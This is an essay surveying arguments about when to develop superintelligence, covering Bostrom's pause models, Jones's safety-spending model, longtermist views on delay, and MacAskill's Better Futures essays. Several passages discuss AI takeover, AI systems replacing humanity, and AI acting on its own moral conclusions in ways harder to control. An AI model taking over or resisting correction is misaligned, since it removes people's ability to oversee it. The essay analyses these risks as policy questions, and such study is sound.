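Bostrom replied to another reader that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would make it best to wait longer for superintelligence. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing preservation methods work, but hardly anyone uses them. Progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

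Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate drops to its post-superintelligence level as soon as a deployable system exists. At a discount rate of 3%, the best pauses grow longer but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains come early and partly because the discount rate makes people impatient. At 1.5%, the best pauses are longer still, particularly if the risk starts high. Medical progress would remove most of the urgency, but even if nobody died at all, people might still want to launch eventually, provided that life afterwards would be much better, they gave later benefits less weight, and safety kept improving.

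Another reader questioned whether everyone would get the long lives. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy would still rise enough to justify a 77% risk of death, but the other nine-tenths would face that risk without any benefit. Others feared that whoever controlled the AI would keep everyone else in servitude. If such an outcome meant 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years would be good, each percentage point of risk of servitude would count as much as two points of risk of death.

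### Jones's model of safety spending

Delay is only one way to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that advanced AI will arrive and calculates how much people should spend to reduce the danger. He places no value on future generations in his main results.

US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. This is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but it would protect a person for the rest of their life. If spending could remove the whole risk, it would be worth spending between 5% and 10% of income a year over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arise. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk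 was about 0.3%.

In the model, a person divides a decade's income between consumption, c, and safety, x. At the end of the decade there is a single chance, δ(x), that everyone dies, and this chance falls as spending on safety rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, worth V, which the person discounts by a factor β because it comes later. The best level of spending satisfies:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

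People should keep spending on safety until one more dollar of it is worth the same as one more dollar of consumption. The value of that dollar of safety is the amount by which it lowers the chance of death, multiplied by the value of the life it might save. If even the first dollar is worth more as consumption, they should spend nothing on safety.

If s is the share of income spent on safety, the same condition becomes:

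s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. It is about 180, because a life is valued at about $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the product of the three is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income on safety.

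In the full calculation, Jones assumes a 1% risk and that money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
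|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the last row, the future generation is as large as the present one. Jones values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average living American, who is about 40. Survival is then worth three times as much as before, and spending nearly doubles. But the extra money achieves little, because spending can remove at most half of the original 1% risk.

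Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In 33.1% of all runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did very little to reduce it. Lowering the assumed baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% would be enough to make the best spending zero. When one future generation also counted, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 15%.

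These percentages look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about $88,000 a person, even if annual income is only $56,000, the average consumption. That spending reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year units but the value of a remaining life in single years of consumption, so it uses about 180 where it should use 18.

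With the units matched, the best level of spending is 15.8% a year for a risk of 10% and 8.3% a year for a risk of 5%. Under the other baseline assumptions, spending would be justified only if the risk were above about 2.4%, so a risk of 1% would justify none. The simulation results need a similar correction. Large budgets are still justified for anyone who shares the view of many AI researchers. In a survey that Jones cites, their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

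The corrected model probably understates what small budgets can achieve. It implies that the first 1% of a year's GDP would remove only 0.7% of the removable risk, but the first few billion dollars in a small field can pay for its most promising work. The $10 million figure gives a simpler test that doesn't depend on the model's shape. A programme that costs each American $100 is worth having if it lowers their chance of death by at least one in 100,000.

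### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and its limits

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of test to nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people or more. If the danger is the same in every decade, the chance in the next one is about 1.85%. Since at least five out of every nine people would die, each American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

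AI accounts for more than half of that 1%, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. Spreading the risk evenly over the century is also doubtful. If very powerful AI arrives within a decade, much of its danger will fall in that decade.

At $10 million a life, removing a tenth of the 1% risk would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion for a population of 340 million. Possible measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, and safer laboratories. For AI, Shulman and Thornley suggest much more work on making systems follow human intentions, and cautious deployment that leaves time for testing. They conclude that many measures would pass the test governments already use for other spending, even if future generations did not matter. This argument concerns the cost of particular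 measures, so it doesn't depend on Jones's shares of GDP.

Shulman and Thornley prefer cost-benefit analysis to the best-known longtermist argument because they think that argument would justify too much. Häggström quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. A government that acted on such figures could impose enormous sacrifices on its citizens for tiny improvements in humanity's prospects, and voters would reject this. Someone can regard extinction as uniquely terrible without going that far, but they would still need some way to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and cost-benefit analysis provides one.

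This approach leaves out some things longtermists want. A well-stocked refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild would be valuable for the long-run future but would do almost nothing for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call such projects "pure longtermist goods". They think governments should fund them only as much as people today are willing to pay for them, and that longtermists should try to increase that willingness by making their case. They expect the resulting policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

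That is plausible for measures that cost money, since the most effective ones are worth funding on either view. It is less plausible for a long delay to AI, because people alive today might die as a result.

### Accepting a risk while paying to reduce it

Bostrom's results seem to support taking enormous risks, while Jones's seem to support spending heavily to avoid small ones. The results are compatible, since both come from putting a high value on the remaining years of people alive today. Jones also found, in an earlier model of growth and extinction risk, that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality.

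Suppose a launch has a 10% risk of killing everyone and otherwise gives people 1,400 years of life. Their life expectancy is then 1,260 years with the launch, compared with 40 without it. If extra safety work could cut the risk to 9% without delaying the launch, it would add 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. At $10 million for 40 years of life, those 14 years are worth $3.5 million per person, or about $1.4 million after allowing for the declining value of extra years. Few people could pay that much, but it is many times the $100,000 that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth without the longer life. The prospect of a much longer life therefore makes people willing to accept a large risk, but it also makes each reduction in that risk more valuable to them.

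If the same reduction took a year, expected life would fall from 1,260 years to about 1,243, because some people would die during the wait. A year of delay would have to reduce risk by more than that to be worthwhile for people alive today.

People who count only the living should therefore look first for measures that reduce the risk without delaying the launch. They could pay for more safety researchers, set aside more computing power for safety experiments, or test systems while developers are still building them. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would probably also slow AI down, which people who already want a delay would see as another reason for it. Funding the research from general taxation would largely avoid the slowdown.

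Some safety work takes time however well funded it is. New researchers take years to train, and some experiments have to wait until the most powerful system exists. Once the fast measures are in place, people alive today still have to decide how long to wait for the slow ones.

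## The longtermist case for putting survival before speed

People who count future generations have reason to wait much longer for a safer launch than people who count only the living. The best-known argument for this, from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), starts with an apparent reason to hurry.

Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than 10 trillion people from ever existing. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

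Bostrom thinks the total view favours survival over speed, even though it implies that settling the supercluster one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. A civilisation that dies out settles nothing, and galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Suppose galaxies were usable for a billion years, with equal welfare in each. A year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth, so cutting the risk by one point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years", since galaxies last longer than a billion years.

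Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, follows from this. If the value of the future depends almost entirely on whether a catastrophe happens, and hardly at all on when the good years begin, then maximising expected welfare amounts to maximising that chance. Other longtermists have criticised the rule for treating all futures without a catastrophe as roughly equal in value.

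Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by delaying expansion. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to support longtermism usually mean the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly.

The 2003 paper already argued for speed for the sake of people alive at the time, but only by assuming that some of them might live to enjoy the settlement of space. If they had no chance of that, Bostrom wrote, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, which is terrible but comparable to world poverty or disease.

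Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is the best-known later statement of the longtermist argument. It compares the main dangers and, according to the survey *Extinction of the human species*, stresses the moral value that would be lost with humanity's long-term future. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%. By Bostrom's reasoning, lowering that risk by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of delay, so on the total view almost any pause that made AI safer would be worthwhile.

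### How much delay one percentage point is worth

Ten million years is an unrealistic waiting time because the calculation assumes nothing else can go wrong in the meantime. The table shows roughly how the longest acceptable delay changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| The future lasts a billion years and nothing else threatens it | 10 million years |
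| Other dangers carry a 3% risk of extinction per century until AI ends them | 33 years |
| Extinction risk stays at 0.1% a year forever | 10 years |
| Welfare loses 0.5% of its weight each year | 2 years |
| Only people alive today count | 5 months |

The 3% is Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, and the 0.5% is the British government's rate of pure time preference. The last row uses Bostrom's simplest timing model with a low starting risk.

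For a longtermist, the main reason not to wait is the chance that some other disaster strikes first. Suppose an AI launch has a 10% risk of killing everyone, safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, and a successful launch would end the 3% risk per century from other dangers. A longtermist should then wait about 34 years, until the launch risk has fallen to about 0.3%, while someone who counts only people alive today should launch at once.

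A permanent extinction risk of 0.1% a year would undermine the longtermist argument, since humanity could expect to last only another thousand years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that something may well lower the risk permanently, such as space settlements or a benign world government. Even a 5% chance of securing a billion years this way makes the expected future 50 million years long. Longtermists therefore don't have to rely on tiny probabilities, though they do have to believe that lasting safety is achievable.

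### What different axiologies imply about delay

The total view fully supports the argument only if future lives would be good on average. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) concludes that, for someone who has no real idea whether the long-term future is good or bad overall, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

Even someone sure that the future is good might doubt that preventing extinction deserves special priority. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard population models and find that preventing other harms can also have lasting benefits. For example, if population always grows at the same rate, a plague that kills a tenth of humanity makes every later generation a tenth smaller, so preventing it is worth about as much as removing a 10% risk of extinction. Preventing extinction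 deserves special priority only if the population would at least partly recover from a smaller disaster. This objection probably matters little for AI timing, because most people who die during a delay in AI are past having children, so their deaths barely affect the size of later generations.

The average view also favours waiting for safety if advanced AI would make life far better than it has been, as many people expect. A vast number of people living at that higher level would bring the average for all of history close to it, whether they arrived this century or next, so a delay would make little difference. If AI would make life worse than the historical average, the same reasoning counts against survival.

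Critical-level views add up welfare as the total view does, but first subtract a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare. If that level is 30, a future person with a welfare of 80 adds 50, and one with a welfare of 20 subtracts 10 despite having a life worth living. Someone with this view would still put survival first if they expected most lives after AI to be excellent. If they expected a huge population of mediocre lives, they would want a delay that improved those lives, but would see little point in one that only made survival more likely.

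The Asymmetry is the view that people ought to avoid creating bad lives but have no duty to create good ones. On a simple version, extinction is no loss to the happy people who would never exist, so Bostrom's argument for delay no longer applies. The best launch date then depends on the interests of people already alive and on whether a delay would prevent miserable lives. The simple version also seems to imply that humanity should stop having children, since some of them will be miserable. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on his argument in another paper that the Asymmetry doesn't support this conclusion.

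The Asymmetry is hard to turn into a complete theory. Someone who holds it may say that a future of excellent lives is no better than extinction, and that extinction is no better than a future of fairly good lives. But the excellent future is plainly better than the fairly good one, so the three cannot be ranked on a single scale. AI adds uncertainty, because nobody knows which future a launch would bring. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) offers principles for reducing uncertain choices to certain ones, and choices about many people to choices about one. Thomas uses them to reach several complete theories, so the Asymmetry alone does not settle how long to delay AI.

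### Barnett's reply

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster development because it would bring better medicine and greater prosperity to people alive today. He objects that nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years, since even housing experts with plenty of data disagree about what a rule will do over twenty or thirty years. He adds that nobody would agree to a ruinous war just because someone had calculated that its benefits would outweigh its harms over the next billion years.

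Barnett also thinks that AI differs from the disasters Bostrom had in mind. A large asteroid could end all complex life on Earth, but AI systems that killed humanity might go on to settle space themselves. Whether their civilisation would be valuable is a separate dispute. Barnett argues that even if it would not be, delaying AI matters in the long run only if it permanently changes the outcome. A delay might just postpone a handover to AI that would have happened anyway.

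If so, the choice depends on how it affects people alive today. Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a decade's delay that cut it by only one point. He says nearly a billion people would die in that decade, though at today's death rate the number would be about 620 million.

He thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he believes AI models are improving in the same way. He also rejects a general rule of caution before momentous changes, because he sees no reason to think Britain should have industrialised more slowly and because enforced caution limits people's freedom to experiment.

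Opponents of delay also object that the interests of possible future people would outweigh those of everyone alive. If 10²³ possible people each count as much as a living person, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive now would matter less than a one-in-ten-trillion change in the chance that those future people exist. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the total view, whatever they think about AI.

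#### The longtermist answers

A longtermist can avoid such enormous numbers and still disagree with Barnett, who refuses a decade's delay that would cut the risk by one percentage point. If the risk starts at 10%, that delay leads to about 480 million more expected deaths among people alive today. It is still worthwhile for anyone who gives the whole future as much weight as 48 billion lives, or under four centuries of births at today's rate. Capping the future's weight at that level would also keep it from always outweighing the living, because a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

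The objection about prediction is stronger against some forecasts than others. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's post, imagined someone five million years ago trying to predict how the arrival of humans would affect chimpanzees. That person would have missed the details but might have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzee numbers would fall. The long-term effect of extinction is even easier to predict, since if everyone dies there will be no people in a million years. It is much harder to know whether the descendants of survivors would live well, or whether a particular delay makes survival more likely.

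Barnett suggests that humans will eventually lose control, but his argument works only if this is almost certain. Another commenter, Denkenberger, agreed that the loss was likely but pointed out that even a small chance of keeping control permanently would leave the stakes astronomical. Toby Tremlett added that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could sustain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and no AI civilisation would follow.

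Learning from experience works for lifts because people survive the early accidents and build better lifts. This gives little reason for confidence about a system whose first serious failure could kill everyone. Still, Barnett's claim that delay would not reduce the risk is a serious challenge even on longtermist terms, because the total view can justify a very long wait only if waiting improves the odds of survival.

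### How a pause could backfire

The same view that makes delay a minor loss also makes any increase in existential risk extremely bad. A longtermist should therefore oppose a pause that would raise the overall risk even slightly. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Some, such as a recession, would mainly hurt people alive at the time, but others could do lasting damage.

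#### Less careful developers

If only the careful companies stop, others may build superintelligence first. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises an early version of this worry from the writer Scott Alexander, in which campaigners mostly slow down the United States and the companies most willing to listen, so more reckless developers elsewhere decide how safe the first system is and whose values it serves.

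In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) thinks a global pause, ideally lasting decades, offers the best chance of survival. But he opposes asking careful companies to stop alone whatever their rivals do. If a global pause isn't achievable, he would rather these companies stayed ahead, then stopped together just before superintelligence and used their lead for safety research. Two such companies with a joint lead of two months would have two months for that work. Stopping alone now would give up that opportunity, and it is worth doing only if it makes a global pause considerably more likely.

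A government pause that exempted national security could move development into the military. Bostrom fears this would mean less public oversight, perhaps less competent safety work, and a greater risk that someone would use AI to seize power.

#### Heavy enforcement

A pause that nobody could evade would need strong powers of inspection and control. Bostrom worries that the body holding those powers might push the world towards totalitarianism. If that led to a permanent dictatorship, the pause would have caused an existential catastrophe, even if it had prevented one from AI.

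The danger depends on how long the pause lasts and what inspectors have to check. Bostrom describes an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a short time, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle. A ban that lasted until superintelligence could run on ordinary computers would be far more intrusive, because enforcing it might mean monitoring everyone who owned one.

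If enforcement is weak, states that refuse to join or that cheat could keep developing AI in secret. Tightening the rules to stop them adds to the risk of permanent control.

#### A sudden jump at the end

If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause on building stronger AI systems, developers could make a huge leap once it ends. Bostrom thinks this could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because the world would have had less practice living with weaker systems. A pause could also cover chip production, but that would make it costlier and harder to enforce.

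None of this shows that every pause would do more harm than good. *AI pause can be the best course of action* reasonably argues that people should judge the best pause they could realistically get, including any measures to limit side effects. A short pause near the end of development, with a date for restarting, avoids many of the problems of an open-ended ban on all research, but campaigners can't always choose which version politicians adopt.

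### Whether a pause might never end

A longtermist who thinks a great future depends on superintelligence would see a permanent ban as the most serious way a pause could fail. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, and that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. The pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 5%. If the pause instead cut the risk from 50% to 25%, it would be worthwhile as long as that chance was below a third.

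These limits are too strict if humanity could still do well without superintelligence. People might live good lives on Earth for millions of years, or settle space more slowly with ordinary technology. But even a temporary ban could do great harm. If other dangers posed a 3% risk of extinction per century, humanity would have a 26% chance of going extinct during a thousand-year ban.

In his earlier essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett sees a considerable chance of an indefinite ban, and compares it with the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. Those are weak precedents, because few people stand to gain much from human cloning, while governments and companies would have strong reasons to restart AI development.

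Bostrom suggests how leaders could keep extending a temporary pause. On each planned launch date, they might decide that today is too soon, just as people who have resolved to swim may balk at the cold water each time they reach it. New leaders who were neither old nor ill would have their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body could keep postponing the launch.

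In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (late November 2026), the pseudonymous wolajacy argued that a pause would probably end the current AI boom for good. In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on rapidly growing investment and on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Investors frighten easily, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress during which only the chips would keep improving. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

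The argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If chips keep improving, building the same system becomes cheaper, and a smaller group of investors could eventually afford it. A 50-year wait could be a disaster for people alive today, most of whom would die before it ended, but it would do little harm to the long-run future unless another catastrophe came first. A slump in investment would also leave fewer new chips to use when the pause ended, making a sudden jump in AI capabilities less likely.

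Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, had argued earlier that month that the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time was low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares those who fear a permanent stop to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. They seem to her to trust the present generation to act far more than they trust later ones, and to be willing to give up a great deal so that the present generation makes the decision.

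That is a good answer to the fear of a funding slump, since later investors could change their minds. It is a less convincing answer to the fear of a world government able and determined to stop anyone from restarting, because later generations might then want superintelligence and still be unable to build it.

The politics behind a pause might affect how long it lasts. Bostrom thinks a moratorium designed by officials for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one won by a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. Grace wants to tell the general public about the harms of unchecked AI development, and thinks involving them is not very dangerous.

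## The longtermist case for improving the future as well as securing it

Maxipok makes sense if every future without a catastrophe is about equally good. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still end up with a small fraction of the value it could have achieved. If he is right, longtermists should also try to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

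### Survival times quality

The essays estimate the value of the future by multiplying two numbers. The first is the chance of survival, meaning that humanity gets through this century without falling into a nearly worthless future. The second is the expected quality of the future given survival, as a percentage of the best future humanity could realistically reach. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a quality of 10%, which are close to his own views and give an expected value of 8% of that best future.

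Making survival certain would raise the expected value from 8% to 10%, while making quality perfect would raise it to 80%. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe. The comparison depends heavily on the starting figures.

| Chance of survival | Quality if humanity survives | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
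| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

These ratios don't settle where the next year of work should go, because no project can completely solve either problem. With the 80% and 10% figures, a project that lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point adds 0.1 points of value. To match that, a project on quality with the same budget would have to raise quality by 0.125 points, and nobody has good evidence about what that would cost. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) offers a guess that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected, which should leave more easy gains, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel.

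Taken literally, that would leave the 36-fold advantage intact, yet the essay concludes only that improving the future's quality is at least comparable in priority to securing it. This caution is sensible, because a single company can fund research on keeping AI under control, while rules for digital minds or distant stars need many governments to agree. The work might also take so long to produce results that powerful AI arrives first. But preventing AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, and dozens of organisations now work on it.

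Saving a world may also be worth less than the simple model implies, because a world that nearly destroys itself is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a quality of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 1% and a 38% risk. The average quality is still 10% and the average risk is still 20%. But 95% of the catastrophes would happen in the badly run world, so a future saved from catastrophe has an expected quality of only 1.9%. These invented numbers are extreme, but the effect exists wherever high risk and bad government go together.

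Part of the dispute with maxipok is about definitions. The model counts a future as survival if it is worth more than a thousandth as much as the best future, so a mediocre dictatorship that lasted forever could qualify. But on the usual definition of existential catastrophe, a future stuck at 10% of the best future's value counts as one, so followers of maxipok have reason to prevent it. They would still see little point in raising a future's value from 60% to 90% of the best.

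### How a good future could fall short

A future worth a small fraction of the best could still be wonderful to live in, as *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) imagines a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth and beyond. These people might still make a serious moral mistake, such as owning digital minds that would have been much better off with rights, or settling only one solar system when a galaxy of good lives would be billions of times more valuable.

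One mistake could remove most of the future's value, because value may be a product of several factors. If a future scores 94%, 98%, 3%, 89%, 99% and 87% on six things that matter, the average is 78% but the product is about 2%. Whether value works this way is a moral question, and someone who averaged the scores would see much less left to gain.

In these essays, a future is worth 10% of the best if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts the 10% figure for the future they expect if we survive must therefore think that an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction would be better than getting that expected future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that it could still be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf, but many people would take the implication as a sign that 10% is too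 low.

### The premise behind maxipok

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which following maxipok seems to lead to the wrong choice. In it, small terrorist groups have gained the means to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but lost diversity and more authoritarian control would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. Under maxipok, creating the government is the better choice, even though it would reduce expected value from 99% to 95% of the value of a freer surviving civilisation.

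In general, let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ has a total effect of:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The world government adds 1% through survival but loses 5% through quality. Maxipok counts only survival, so it is reliable only if actions rarely affect quality much.

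That would be true if every likely future were either near the best or nearly worthless, and no action could produce anything in between. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously in value. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that maxipok is only a rule of thumb, so the real target must be the stronger claim that nearly everyone trying to do the most good impartially should adopt it. The objection is fair, but people who use a rule of thumb still need to know when it fails.

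#### Convergence and trade

Futures might divide in this way if any reasonably good civilisation kept improving until it was close to the best, as Bostrom has suggested. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) doubts this is likely. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim. They may disagree far more once they can redesign their minds, just as people who walk in different directions from one spot are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes, but a dictator might ask them only how to achieve existing goals.

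Great wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves. So far there is little sign of this. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

Trade is a better reason for hope. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade would achieve less if each group wanted all the resources for a different purpose, and groups might extort one another by threatening to create things the others abhor.

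MacAskill's estimate of quality was under 1% in a book published in 2022. Thinking about these arguments led him to raise it to near 10%, and then to revise it to between 5% and 10%. With an 80% chance of survival, a quality of 1% would make the ratio in the table 396 instead of 36. Because the estimate can change this much in three years, it is a weak basis for setting priorities.

#### Limits on value

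Another defence of maxipok holds that value has a ceiling, and that most surviving futures would come close to it. Many people would agree that a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as things can get. But a similar limit on how bad things can get is hard to believe, because ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If happy people in just one of them would bring value close to its ceiling, while misery kept adding up, then even a tiny chance of misery across all of them could make human survival bad in expectation, and someone who believed that would not follow maxipok either.

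The opposite idea, that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than ordinary good ones, could also support maxipok, because everything else would then be nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. But in straw polls, people generally said they would refuse a gamble between a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

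Even if the best use is that much better, different groups might divide the resources. If people who use them well control 30% of the stars and others waste the rest, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. Giving the first group a slightly larger share would make it slightly better. This seems the most damaging objection to maxipok, because it doesn't depend on agreement about what the best use is. The objection is weaker if value has a low upper limit or if one group ends up controlling everything.

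### Whether early choices would last

A longtermist has little reason to improve laws or values now if later generations will undo the improvements. Wars, revolutions and changes of belief have overturned most past attempts to settle how people should live, so some longtermists think only extinction has predictable effects over millions of years.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) replies that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can, could remove the main causes of such change. Rulers now die, and they cannot make their successors share their aims. With AGI, a dominant government could train a system to enforce a constitution, give it control of robot police and armies, and keep copies of it in many places. The government could periodically reload the original system to check that later versions had not drifted.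 Leaders who no longer aged could stay in power and design citizens who would never want to rebel. Star systems might also be so easy to defend that the first settlers could keep them forever.

A regime would not need all these powers at the start. If it could hold on for 10 years, it might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". His personal judgement, which is not based on a formal model, is that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

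The claim that only extinction has lasting effects is hard to reconcile with worrying about AI takeover. AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so calling this a long-run disaster assumes that events now can affect how good a civilisation is far into the future. Another civilisation might also replace ours if humans went extinct. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build one if most other mammals survived, and gives about even odds that aliens would settle our region of space if nobody from Earth did. If such replacements would be as good as human civilisation, preventing human extinction might be worth only about a quarter as much as it first appears.

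Early choices could also stop mattering because values converge later. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* predicts that a turbulent transition with many competing moral outlooks will give way to a stable period with much more similar ones. But a world that settles on one outlook might have settled on another if the transition had gone differently. Early choices would stop mattering only if nearly every path led to the same outlook, and the doubts about convergence apply to that claim too.

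It is harder to show that anyone can predict which early choices will help. MacAskill suggests that America's founders may yet shape the far future if the United States leads in building superintelligence, and AGI then enforces institutions based on the founders' ideals, though they could hardly have planned for that. AGI could make a set of rules permanent without giving today's campaigners a reliable way to improve those rules.

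### What changes in AI strategy

The proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) are tentative, and MacAskill expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful. They would still shift attention towards decisions that a strategy aimed only at survival might neglect.

People who care about the quality of the future, as well as preventing AI takeover, have more reason to give AI systems good values. Developers can reduce the risk of takeover by making AI accept correction from people or by preventing it from doing harm even if it tries. But leaders may rely heavily on AI advice, and an adviser of good character could push back against selfish plans. If AI took over anyway, a system that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing Earth. MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and motivated to find out what is right. But companies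 will probably prefer predictable models, and a system that acts on its own moral conclusions may be harder to control.

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so early rules about their treatment could affect most of the minds that ever exist. Companies that own digital minds will have a financial reason to train them not to ask for rights. But if digital minds could vote and multiply quickly, they would soon outvote everyone else. MacAskill doesn't claim to know the right arrangement, but he wants public discussion to start before habits and laws become hard to change.

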